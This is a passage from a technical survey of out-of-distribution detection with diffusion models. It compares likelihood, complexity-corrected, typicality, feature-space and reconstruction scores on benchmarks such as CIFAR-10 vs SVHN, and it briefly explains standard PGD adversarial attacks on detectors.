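# Out-of-distribution detection with diffusion models: likelihood, reconstruction and path scores under adversarial attack

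## What is out-of-distribution detection, and how did earlier generative models fail at it?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. A neural network returns an answer for any input of the right size, often a confident one, even when nothing in its training set looked like that input. A detector allows the system to abstain or pass the case to a human expert, which is important in fields such as medicine. Researchers have built many such detectors from generative models, which learn what their training data look like well enough to produce similar data. Diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step, are a recent choice.

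Suppose a detector is trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten categories such as frogs, horses and trucks, and is then given an image from SVHN, a set of house numbers from Google Street View. Images in both sets are 32 pixels square. For this detector, CIFAR-10 photographs are in-distribution (ID), meaning that they come from the same distribution as its training data, and SVHN images are out-of-distribution (OOD). No person would confuse the two, but the detector has seen no house numbers during training, nor any other example of what it should reject. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) defines the unsupervised setting as one in which the designer may use only ID data. The paper names each task with the ID set first, so the running example is "CIFAR-10 vs SVHN".

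### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

The detector reduces each input x to a single number, the OOD score O(x), which ought to be high for unfamiliar inputs. It then compares that number with a threshold λ:

x is OOD if O(x) > λ, and ID otherwise.

*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) points out that an operator can set λ to fix the false-alarm rate using only ID data. The operator scores held-out CIFAR-10 photographs, sets λ at the 95th percentile of their scores, and can then expect about 5% of later CIFAR-10 photographs to raise a false alarm. The operator cannot use the same data to determine what share of house numbers will score below λ and go undetected, since that depends on inputs the operator does not have.

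The right threshold varies with the application, so researchers usually compare detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which covers all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen ID input. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 and random guessing gives 0.5, though some papers write these as 100 and 50. Below 0.5, the detector gives the ID input the higher score more often than not. At 0.06, for instance, it ranks the photograph as stranger than the house number in about 94 out of 100 random pairs, so the score separates the two sets quite well but in the wrong direction.

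### The SVHN failure

The classic recipe for an unsupervised detector, which goes back at least to Christopher Bishop's work in 1994, is to fit a probability density p(x) to the training data and to distrust any input whose density is low. The OOD score is then −log p(x). By 2018 several families of deep generative model could do this for images. A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that turns an image into a vector with a simple Gaussian distribution, and it gives an exact density through the change-of-variables formula:

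log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

Here p_Z is the Gaussian density, and the last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes space around x. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN assigns each pixel value a probability given the pixels before it, then multiplies these probabilities to get the image's likelihood. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the image into a short code, decodes it, and gives a lower bound on the likelihood.

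Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained all three kinds of model on CIFAR-10, and all three gave SVHN digits a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 photographs. Glow, a flow, averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on SVHN images. Bits per dimension is −log₂ p(x) divided by the 3,072 pixel values of an image (32 × 32 × 3), so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. The gap is about 3,300 bits per image. The whole SVHN histogram was shifted toward higher likelihood, so outliers did not cause the gap.

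Nalisnick and colleagues also tried several ways to remove the effect. Averaging five independently trained Glows left the gap nearly unchanged. Stopping training early would not have helped, because the curves for the two datasets never crossed. A Glow whose volume term is the same for every input, which removes one possible cause from the formula above, still assigned higher likelihood to SVHN. However, a Glow trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

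Three later papers reported AUROC figures for this failure on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN: *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019), *Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020), and *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (Graham, Nachev and colleagues, 2022).

| Model trained on CIFAR-10 | OOD score | AUROC against SVHN | Source |
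|---|---|---|---|
| Glow (flow) | negative log-likelihood | 0.061 | Graham and colleagues |
| Glow (flow) | negative log-likelihood | 0.083 | Serrà and colleagues |
| PixelCNN++ (autoregressive) | negative log-likelihood | 0.083 | Serrà and colleagues |
| VAE | negative log-likelihood (estimated) | 0.161 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Autoencoder | reconstruction error | 0.032 | Graham and colleagues |

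The last row is a plain autoencoder, which does not use likelihood. It compresses an image through a narrow bottleneck and restores it, and the OOD score is the distance between the image and its restoration. The method assumes that a network trained on photographs will restore photographs well and anything else badly. But the autoencoder restored house numbers better than photographs, and its AUROC was even worse than Glow's. Graham and colleagues observed that autoencoders do well when the ID images have simpler textures than the OOD images and fail in the reverse case. A network with enough capacity to restore frogs and trucks can also restore a smooth digit on a plain background. The width of the bottleneck is also hard to choose, because the network restores even ID images badly if it is too narrow and copies everything if it is too wide.

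An operator with only ID data can't know when flipping the sign of the score would help. A flip would raise an AUROC of 0.06 to 0.94, but it would ruin detection on other dataset pairs. Serrà and colleagues' Glow separated CIFAR-10 from uniform random noise with an AUROC of 1.000, which a flip would reduce to 0. Graham and colleagues measured 0.990 for a Glow trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10, which a flip would reduce to 0.010.

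### Two explanations and a dispute

One common explanation is input complexity, or how hard an image is to compress. Serrà and colleagues found that the log-likelihoods from their CIFAR-10 models fell as the losslessly compressed size of the image rose, with a correlation stronger than −0.9. Subtracting the compressed size from the negative log-likelihood raised Glow's AUROC on SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950.

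*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al., 2019) argues that a model's samples need not fall where its density is highest. For example, a standard Gaussian in d dimensions is densest at its mean, but when d is large, nearly all its samples lie at a distance of about √d from the mean. A detector should therefore flag likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low.

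Neither idea solves the problem in practice. When Graham and colleagues applied a single-image typicality test to Glow, the AUROC on SVHN rose to 0.886, but on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, it was 0.403, worse than random guessing.

The deeper disagreement is about whether a perfect model would fail too. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an identity that Anthony Caterini and Gabriel Loaiza-Ganem used in 2022. Write P for the ID distribution, Q for the OOD distribution and M for the model. The average log-likelihood of ID data minus that of OOD data then equals

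KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P)

where H is entropy, roughly the spread of a distribution, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly M describes the data. If SVHN has much lower entropy than CIFAR-10, the last two terms are strongly negative and can outweigh the rest even when M fits P well. The catch lies in KL(Q‖M). If the true distribution of photographs gives house numbers next to no density, then for a perfect model that term is enormous and the ranking comes out right. On this view the failure needs a model that has put density where it should not, and Bomatter and colleagues report that a 2021 analysis by Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath did blame estimation error in place of typicality. Since nobody knows the true density of photographs, experiments on real images cannot easily decide between the two.

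### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model learns by repairing images that someone has deliberately spoiled. The spoiling follows a fixed rule. For a clean image x and a noise level t, the noisy image is

x_t = α_t x + β_t n

where n is fresh Gaussian noise, one independent draw for each pixel value. At t = 0 the weight α_t is 1 and β_t is 0, so nothing has changed. As t grows, α_t shrinks towards 0 and β_t rises towards 1, until x_t is practically pure noise. In the most common version α_t² + β_t² = 1. (Diffusion papers usually write the noise as ε, a letter that papers on attacks need for something else, and many of them use β_t for the noise added in a single small step.)

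A neural network, the denoiser, receives x_t and t and predicts the noise that went in. Call its prediction n_θ(x_t, t), where θ stands for the network's weights. Training picks a random image, a random noise level and a random n, and adjusts θ to reduce the squared error

L(θ) = E ‖n − n_θ(x_t, t)‖²

A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the clean image, because the noising rule can be solved for x:

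x̂ = (x_t − β_t n_θ(x_t, t)) / α_t

Many clean images could have led to the same noisy one, and the prediction with the least squared error is an average over them. This average is close to the original at low noise levels but blurry at high ones. To produce a sharp picture, the model therefore starts from pure noise and moves to slightly lower noise levels step by step, making a new prediction each time. The denoiser's output also carries information about likelihood, because up to a factor of −β_t it approximates the gradient of the log-density of noisy images. The literature calls this gradient the "score", but it is unrelated to an OOD score.

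A diffusion model can start from a real image with some noise added, instead of from pure noise, and denoise it. With little noise, the result stays close to the input. With a lot, the model fills in most of the picture from what it learned in training, and with full noise it produces a new image unrelated to the input. Graham and colleagues describe the amount of noise as an information bottleneck outside the network. An autoencoder's designer has to fix the bottleneck's width before training, but the user of a diffusion model can choose the noise level for each input after training and try many levels on the same network.

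A diffusion model offers several OOD scores. A likelihood score uses the density that the model assigns to the input. Heng and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.091 for one such score on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. A reconstruction score is the distance between the input and its restoration after partial noising. A path score is another statistic computed from the denoiser's outputs or internal responses across timesteps t.

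### The attacker

None of the experiments so far included an attacker trying to deceive the detector. An attacker can try to make an OOD input look familiar, so that a house number passes as a photograph. They can also try to make an ID input look strange, so that the detector rejects legitimate inputs and the system becomes useless or its operators stop trusting the alarms.

A perturbation budget ε limits how much the attacker may change an image. Under the usual measure, the l-infinity norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. A common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0–255 pixel scale, about 3% of the range. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) uses 2/255 for higher-resolution images. The limit is meant to keep the change small enough that a person would still see the same house number, so the correct answer stays the same.

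Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they have the detector's weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, they lack the weights, so they either query the detector or craft the perturbation on a different model and hope it transfers.

The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps within the budget. In the form that Mirzaei and colleagues use against OOD scores, each step is

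x^(k+1) = Π[ x^(k) + a · y · sign(∇O(x^(k))) ]

The gradient ∇O gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the OOD score. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel value moves by the same step a. The factor y is +1 for an ID input, whose score the attacker wants to raise, and −1 for an OOD input, whose score the attacker wants to lower. The projection Π then moves any pixel value that is more than ε from the original back to that limit. An implementation also keeps the values within the valid range for an image. The attack typically starts at a random point within the budget and uses a = 2.5 ε/N for N steps, which makes a = 2/255 for ten steps at ε = 8/255. A diffusion-based score may involve random noise, in which case the gradient changes from one draw to the next and the attacker needs additional techniques.

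Such small changes can have a large effect because they add up across the image. To a first approximation, the attacker can shift the score by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients over all 3,072 pixel values. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, found that detectors built on classifiers got substantially worse under attacks with a budget of only 1/255 and ten steps. The attacks moved confidence towards 0 for CIFAR-10 photographs and towards 1 for SVHN digits.

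Robust AUROC is the AUROC computed from the scores of the attacked inputs. It depends heavily on which inputs the attacker may change. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) tested a strong detector based on a vision transformer, a type of image classifier, with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and results averaged over eight OOD datasets that did not include SVHN. Without an attack, the detector's AUROC was 0.995. With ten PGD steps at 8/255, attacking only the OOD images reduced it to 0.495, attacking only the ID images to 0.136, and attacking both to 0.000. Attacking both in effect doubles the budget, because the two sets of scores move towards and then past each other.

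A robust AUROC also depends on the attack used to measure it, and a stronger attack may lower it. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained a detector on attacked images, and it kept an AUROC of 0.693 when both the in-distribution and OOD images were attacked with 100 white-box PGD steps. Against perturbations generated on other models it scored between 0.865 and 0.928, so a black-box test alone would have overstated its robustness. The target of the attack matters too. OSAD, an earlier defence, had an AUROC of 0.813 when the attack targeted its classifier and 0.544 when it targeted the OOD score.

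## Do diffusion likelihoods repeat the SVHN failure?

Diffusion likelihoods repeat the SVHN failure when the model works directly on pixels. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 gives higher likelihoods to SVHN house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs, about as consistently as Glow does. The denoiser only predicts noise, but there are two ways to compute a likelihood from it.

### A bound from denoising errors

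A diffusion model generates an image through a chain of T small denoising steps, from pure noise x_T to the clean image x. The probability that it produces a particular x is a sum over all the chains of noisy images that could end there. Nobody can compute that sum, but the noising process picks out the chains that matter. Averaging over noisy versions of x gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood, the variational bound:

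log p(x) ≥ E[log p_θ(x | x_1)] − KL(q(x_T | x) ‖ p(x_T)) − Σ_t E[KL(q(x_{t−1} | x_t, x) ‖ p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t))]

The first term measures how well the last step recovers the exact pixel values. The second is close to zero, because every image ends up as practically the same pure noise. Most of the information is in the sum, where each term compares two distributions over the slightly cleaner image x_{t−1}, namely q, which depends on both x_t and the clean image, and the model's p_θ, which depends on x_t alone.

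Both distributions are Gaussian. If they have the same variance, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their means, divided by twice that variance. The means differ only because the model uses its estimate x̂ where q uses the true x, and an error in x̂ is a rescaled error in the predicted noise. So each term becomes

w_t ‖n − n_θ(x_t, t)‖², with w_t = ½ (SNR_{t−1} / SNR_t − 1)

where SNR_t = α_t² / β_t² is the signal-to-noise ratio at noise level t. An image's negative log-likelihood is therefore at most a weighted sum of the denoiser's squared errors on noisy copies of it, plus the two small end terms. The usual training loss adds up the same errors with equal weights. The bound's weights are heavy at low noise levels under the usual schedules, because the signal-to-noise ratio falls by a large factor from one step to the next there. Scoring one image means adding noise at every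 level and running the denoiser once per level, which Heng and colleagues count as 1,000 network evaluations.

### A density from the probability-flow ODE

The second way replaces random noising with a deterministic process. In continuous time, noising follows the stochastic differential equation dx = f(x, t) dt + g(t) dw, in which f shrinks the image, g sets how fast noise comes in, and w is Brownian motion. The density p_t of the noisy images then obeys the Fokker–Planck equation:

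∂p_t/∂t = −∇·(f p_t) + ½ g² ∇²p_t

Since ∇²p_t = ∇·(p_t ∇log p_t), the noise term can go inside the first bracket:

∂p_t/∂t = −∇·(F p_t), with F = f − ½ g² ∇log p_t

This equation describes a density that flows without randomness along dx/dt = F(x, t), which is called the probability-flow ODE. An image takes a different path under this ODE than under random noising, but the distribution of images at each noise level is the same. We can compute F because the denoiser approximates the gradient, ∇log p_t(x) ≈ −n_θ(x, t)/β_t.

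Along such a path, the log-density falls at the rate at which the flow spreads out, which is the divergence ∇·F. Adding this up from the clean image to pure noise gives

log p_0(x) = log p_T(x(T)) + ∫₀ᵀ ∇·F(x(t), t) dt

This is the continuous version of Glow's formula, with the integral in place of the log-determinant.

The divergence is the sum of the diagonal entries of F's Jacobian matrix J. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 of them, and each one takes a separate backward pass through the network to compute. The Skilling–Hutchinson estimator needs only one pass. It draws a random vector v whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and computes vᵀJv = Σ v_i v_j J_ij. The average of v_i v_j is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so the average of vᵀJv is the divergence. Papers call the resulting likelihood exact, but it still has error from the ODE solver and from the randomness of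 v.

### The house numbers again

Heng and colleagues tested the variational bound, using a pretrained network from Improved DDPM (2021) for CIFAR-10 and training their own with the same settings for SVHN. The AUROC was 0.091 for CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and 0.105 for CelebA vs SVHN. With SVHN as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, it was 0.990, the same asymmetry Nalisnick and colleagues found in Glow. The bound was often of little use on pairs without SVHN too, with an AUROC of 0.574 for CIFAR-10 vs CelebA and 0.521 for CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 other categories.

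Two other groups got the same result with their own models. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 and again found lower negative log-likelihoods for SVHN than for CIFAR-10. They published histograms but no AUROC. Bomatter and colleagues used flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network learns the velocity from noise to image along a straight line. They computed likelihoods by the ODE route, using the change-of-variables integral, and got an AUROC of 0.105 for CIFAR-10 vs SVHN (95% confidence interval 0.100 to 0.110). This calculation does not use a bound, so the failure is not an artefact of using one.

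Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, trace the failure to the low noise levels. Faint noise is easy to predict on a plain background, where any speckle must be noise, but much harder to predict on fur or foliage, where noise and texture look alike. A simple image therefore has small errors at low noise, and so a high likelihood, even if the training data contained nothing like it. Their clearest example is a model trained on FashionMNIST (small grey images of clothing) and tested on MNIST (handwritten digits). The digits had smaller errors at low noise levels, and the clothing had smaller errors at higher levels. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, however, the house numbers in SVHN had smaller errors at every noise level.

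Bomatter and colleagues found a similar pattern in damaged photographs. They scored CIFAR-10 images corrupted in 19 ways by a standard benchmark. Added pixel noise was easy to detect, with an AUROC of 1.00. But the likelihood was usually higher for blurred or contrast-altered photographs than for intact ones, with AUROCs of 0.20 for Gaussian blur and 0.19 for altered contrast.

Goodier and Campbell report a conflicting result, an AUROC of 0.941 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN for their bound before any correction. Their version departs from the true bound by using absolute errors instead of squared ones, and weights that rise from 0.5 at the lowest noise level to 1.5 at the highest. They also tested only 1,000 images from each set. Giving less weight to low noise levels could reduce the failure but could hardly reverse it. Their own error curves are higher for CIFAR-10 than for SVHN at every noise level,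 so any positive weighting makes the CIFAR-10 images look more anomalous on average. The sign of the score may have been flipped, which would turn an AUROC of 0.059, close to what everyone else found, into 0.941. That is only a guess at the cause, but the reported figure is weak evidence that diffusion likelihoods work.

### Repairs in pixel space

The table gives AUROCs for the plain likelihood and for three kinds of correction, on four dataset pairs with the ID set first.

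| Score | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | CelebA vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational bound | 0.091 | 0.990 | 0.105 | 0.574 | Heng and colleagues |
| ODE likelihood | 0.105 | 0.980 | 0.179 | 0.496 | Bomatter and colleagues |
| Bound, corrected for complexity | 0.921 | 0.080 | 0.972 | 0.516 | Heng and colleagues |
| ODE likelihood, corrected for complexity | 0.782 | 0.729 | 0.077 | 0.615 | Bomatter and colleagues |
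| ODE likelihood, typicality test | 0.790 | 0.954 | 0.656 | 0.421 | Bomatter and colleagues |
| Noise-space test | 0.946 | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.671 | Bomatter and colleagues |

The complexity correction that worked for Glow subtracts an image's compressed size from its negative log-likelihood. In Heng and colleagues' test, it raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 vs SVHN to 0.921 but lowered it for the reverse pair from 0.990 to 0.080. The average over all twelve pairs in their comparison fell from 0.689 to 0.451, which is worse than guessing. The correction seems to have replaced a bias towards simple images with a bias towards complex ones.

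Bomatter and colleagues also found that the correction made detection worse, but on different pairs. With PNG as the compressor, the reverse pair still did fairly well at 0.729, but CelebA vs SVHN scored 0.077, compared with 0.972 in Heng and colleagues' results. The two groups used different models, different likelihoods and different code for the compressed size, and nobody has worked out which of these differences matters. An operator who has only ID data couldn't tell in advance which result to expect.

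Goodier and Campbell's repair needs no compressor. Their complexity-corrected likelihood ratio (CCLR) is

CCLR = L_{<k} − L_{<T}

where L_{<k} is the average weighted error over noise levels below a cut-off k, and L_{<T} is the average over all levels. A low value marks an OOD input. The low-noise errors mostly reflect complexity, so they can stand in for the background model that some earlier methods had to train separately. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN the AUROC was 0.964 with the cut-off at half the range, and between 0.947 and 0.960 for smaller cut-offs. On FashionMNIST vs MNIST it was 0.985 at half the range and 1.000 for every smaller cut-off. Each image takes 300 network evaluations at the half-range cut-off, and more as the cut-off shrinks.

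Goodier and Campbell give AUROCs only for those two pairs, and in both the ID images are the more complex ones. This is a serious gap because a simple image has small errors at low noise, which lowers CCLR whether or not the image is OOD. With a model trained on house numbers, CCLR could easily flag the simplest house numbers ahead of photographs, as the plain complexity correction did in Heng and colleagues' experiments.

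For a single image, the typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues uses the OOD score |−log p(x) − H|, where H is the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-Preserving Maps* (Li, Basri and Kluger, 2025) applies this test to a diffusion model that estimates density unusually well. A cascaded model first generates a small, coarse image and then adds detail in stages. Ordinary cascades make the likelihood of the final image hard to compute, because it requires integrating over all the intermediate images. Li and colleagues split the image with a wavelet transform, which separates coarse content from detail without changing volume, so the joint density of the pieces equals the density of the image.

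Their model needed 2.35 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, against 2.49 for the earlier variational diffusion model (VDM) and 3.35 for Glow. With the typicality test, it reached an AUROC of 0.74 on SVHN, and a variant with a Laplacian pyramid decomposition reached 0.71, while the plain VDM reached 0.53. The better density helped, but the model still misranked about a quarter of all pairs of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images despite setting a record on density.

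Part of the trouble is that CIFAR-10 images vary enormously in likelihood. Bomatter and colleagues found that the images the typicality test flagged most strongly were ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures with plain backgrounds, whose likelihood is unusually high. The test can also fall below chance when the likelihoods of OOD images cluster near the ID average, because those images then look more typical than real ID images do. This is how it scored 0.421 on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA. Two other corrections also stayed below chance on that pair. Density of states estimation, which combines the likelihood with its two components, scored 0.432, and WAIC, which penalises disagreement within an ensemble of five models, scored 0.450. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, WAIC scored only 0.332.

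The method in the last row of the table uses the ODE without the density. The endpoint x(T) affects the likelihood only through its length, because the log-density of a standard Gaussian is −½‖x(T)‖² plus a constant. Any endpoint of length about 55, the square root of 3,072, therefore gets a typical log-density, even if its entries form a checkerboard. Bomatter and colleagues instead check whether the entries look like 3,072 independent draws from a standard Gaussian. One statistic compares their histogram with the Gaussian curve, and another detects regular patterns in their frequency spectrum. The OOD score is whichever statistic is more extreme relative to held-out ID images.

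This gave 0.946 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN without sacrificing performance on the reverse pair. It was also the only method in the comparison that ranked real OOD images among the most suspicious. It is weak on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, at 0.671, and it flags some ID images because large patches of constant colour in them stay visible in the endpoint.

### Likelihood in an encoder's feature space

A more drastic repair is to model image features instead of pixels. A pretrained image network, the encoder, turns each image into a feature vector, and a small diffusion model learns the density of the ID vectors. An encoder trained to recognise objects discards much of the detail that makes house numbers easy to predict. Ding and colleagues showed that a diffusion model on features from a CIFAR-10 classifier separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN, where their pixel model had failed. Feature models also need little compute.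 Theirs trained in about 12 minutes on one graphics card and scored 1,500 feature vectors per second.

Their main test used ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, as ID data and four other image collections as OOD data. The next table gives the average AUROC for nine encoders. The comparison column shows the better of two simple methods that, like the likelihood, need no labels. One uses the distance to the nearest ID training features, and the other uses the size of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of variation in the ID data.

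| Encoder | Diffusion likelihood | Better simple method |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.952 | 0.929 |
| DINOv2 | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| Swin | 0.916 | 0.929 |
| DINO | 0.872 | 0.900 |
| ResNet-50d | 0.832 | 0.897 |
| DeiT | 0.829 | 0.855 |
| RepVGG | 0.820 | 0.878 |
| BiT | 0.817 | 0.852 |
| MAE | 0.638 | 0.666 |

The likelihood did clearly better with one encoder, tied with another and did worse with the other seven. The choice of encoder mattered far more than the choice of score. All three convolutional networks (ResNet-50d, RepVGG and BiT) did poorly, possibly because their feature vectors have 2,048 or more entries, against 768 for ViT. When Ding and colleagues also gave the diffusion model the classifier's predicted category, the result with ViT was 0.964, slightly better than the 0.962 of the strongest existing method. One advantage of the likelihood is that it has no detection settings to tune,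 whereas the nearest-neighbour method needs a number of neighbours, for which they chose the best of ten values.

The ViT encoder was trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger labelled collection than the ID set, so the detector relies on a lot of outside knowledge about what images contain. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used a more modest encoder, a ResNet-18 that the standard OpenOOD benchmark supplies for each ID set. They trained a VDM on its features and computed likelihoods through the ODE. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN the AUROC was 0.933, compared with 0.927 for nearest neighbours and 0.945 for the best competing method. The Gaussian density of the endpoint alone, without the integral, gave 0.939.

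The same method performed poorly on a harder dataset. With ImageNet-200 as the ID set, the likelihood's AUROC was 0.522 on similar OOD images and 0.638 on clearly different ones. Nearest neighbours scored 0.816 and 0.932. Even a plain Gaussian, fitted to the same features in under a minute on a laptop processor, scored 0.709 and 0.772. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small for 200 categories. If so, the fault is in the density estimate rather than the features, even though working in feature space was meant to make density estimation easier.

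One of their scores, which uses the denoising error directly, did much better there, at 0.809 and 0.857. It measures the error at the highest noise level for each of the classifier's top five categories and checks whether one stands out. This is more like a test of the classifier's confidence than a density estimate.

### Would a perfect density be enough?

Järve and colleagues prove that it would, under one condition. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, the best score for telling two known distributions apart is the ratio of their densities:

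r(x) = p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x)

The likelihood ratio r(x) = p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x) catches at least as many OOD inputs as any other score at any given false-alarm rate. If OOD data are uniform, p_OOD is a constant c, so r(x) = c / p_ID(x). Ranking inputs by r is then the same as ranking them from lowest to highest ID density, so the density detector has the best possible AUROC. Bishop reached the corresponding conclusion for a single threshold in the 1990s.

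Uniform data in pixel space means independent random pixel values, which look like television static. Likelihood detects static almost perfectly, with Li and colleagues' models, the plain VDM and Glow all scoring 1.0. Images of house numbers look nothing like static, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

The condition also depends on how the data are written down. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the change-of-variables formula. If an invertible function f re-encodes the data, the density of the re-encoded point is

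p(f(x)) = p(x) · |det ∂f/∂x|⁻¹

Applying the same new brightness curve to every photograph loses no information, but it changes their densities and can change which of two images has the higher density. Le Lan and Dinh argue that such a change shouldn't affect whether an input is an outlier, at least for a detector with unlimited data and a perfect model.

They then take the argument to its limit with the Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement, which can re-encode any well-behaved distribution by replacing each coordinate with its cumulative probability given the earlier ones. The ID data then fill a unit cube evenly, with density 1 everywhere. Neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can single out anything in that cube, although the images are still the same. Other re-encodings can give each point any chosen density.

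Re-encoding the data does not change the ratio r(x), because the volume factor appears in both densities and cancels. A detector that uses p_ID alone in effect assumes that OOD data are uniform in whatever coordinates the files use. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) attributes the SVHN failure to the low entropy of house numbers. That explanation also depends on the coordinates, because re-encoding changes entropies but not KL divergences.

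In this view, the complexity correction is a different assumption about p_OOD. A compressor's code lengths define a rough probability model of images in general, with shorter codes for more probable images, and subtracting the code length puts that model in the numerator of r. The correction works when the OOD data resemble images with short codes and can fail badly when they don't.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that OOD detection requires some assumption about which OOD distributions will occur. For any score that reduces an input to one number, even one that uses the true ID density, there are OOD distributions on which it does no better than guessing. For example, if all ID images have the same density, a source that repeatedly produces only a few of them gives the same densities as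 the ID data, so a density score can't separate the two.

Yet Zhang and colleagues don't conclude that density is useless. They think CIFAR-10 and SVHN should be assumed to have disjoint support, meaning that the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs would never produce a house number. A perfect model would then give every house number a density of zero and every photograph a positive density, so the AUROC would be 1. The re-encoding argument doesn't apply in this case, because zero times any volume factor is still zero, and Le Lan and Dinh's proofs assume a density above zero everywhere.

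The dispute is therefore about where OOD inputs lie. If they have zero density under the true ID distribution, a perfect density estimate is enough to detect them, and the observed failures are estimation errors. If they have any density there, a perfect estimate is enough only when they are distributed in a particular way, such as uniformly in the chosen coordinates. Zhang and colleagues show that when the supports overlap, a wrong model can detect OOD inputs better than the true distribution.

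*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020), by contrast, argues that the failure of raw likelihood need not mean that the model is badly calibrated, because a generalised typicality test worked well on the usual benchmarks. That is a fair caution, but typicality tests later scored 0.421 and 0.74 with modern models, which makes it harder to believe that the likelihoods were sound.

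A tiny estimation error is also enough to cause the failure. A model could put all but a millionth of its probability on a perfect copy of the CIFAR-10 distribution and the last millionth on a perfect copy of SVHN. A thousand samples from it would almost certainly include no house numbers, and its likelihood on photographs would be only about a millionth of a bit per image below a perfect model's. On house numbers, its likelihood would be only 20 bits per image below that of a perfect SVHN model. That is small compared with the 3,300 bits by which Glow's likelihood was higher on house numbers than on photographs. The model would therefore repeat the SVHN failure almost in full, and neither its samples nor its likelihood on held-out photographs would reveal the problem.

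## Do partial-noise reconstruction scores avoid the failure?

A reconstruction score avoids the SVHN failure on CIFAR-10 if it compares the image with its restoration by a perceptual distance, and usually repeats the failure if it compares them pixel by pixel. Dropping the density does not help by itself, because the pixel error of a restoration contains the same quantity as the likelihood. For a restoration x̂ made in a single call to the denoiser, the difference from the original is

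x − x̂ = (β_t / α_t) (n_θ(x_t, t) − n)

The squared pixel error is therefore the denoiser's squared error on the noise, divided by the signal-to-noise ratio SNR_t. The variational bound adds up the same errors with different weights. Goodier and Campbell found that a CIFAR-10 model makes smaller errors on house numbers than on photographs at every noise level, so a one-step pixel score should rank house numbers as more familiar whichever noise levels it uses. Denoising in many steps or measuring distance in another way could change this ranking.

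### From one noise level to a hundred

Reconstruction can distinguish OOD inputs from ID ones only at intermediate noise levels. With too little noise, the model returns a near copy of any input, and with too much, it generates a new image even for ID inputs. At intermediate levels, the noise hides fine detail but leaves the outline, and the denoiser fills in the detail from what it learned in training, so the result resembles the original if it is ID but not if it is OOD.

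Graham and colleagues saw this with a model trained on SVHN. Its reconstructions of house numbers still resembled the originals after noising to t = 500 or 600 on a scale of 1,000. Its reconstructions of CIFAR-10 photographs and CelebA faces began to look different from the originals after t = 100 and were almost unrecognisable by t = 400. Above about t = 700, the model mostly produced new house numbers, whatever the input.

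AnoDDPM, a 2022 method by Julian Wyatt and colleagues for finding local anomalies in images, uses a single noise level tuned to the dataset. It replaces Gaussian noise with simplex noise, which varies smoothly across the image and so disturbs larger shapes as well as fine detail. Graham and colleagues adapted the method to whole images but went back to Gaussian noise because simplex noise made OOD detection worse. They scored each image by the pixel error of its restoration from t = 250. The AUROC was 0.378 for CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and 0.904 for SVHN vs CIFAR-10. Starting from t = 500 raised the first to 0.510 but lowered the second to 0.748, so neither level worked well on both pairs.

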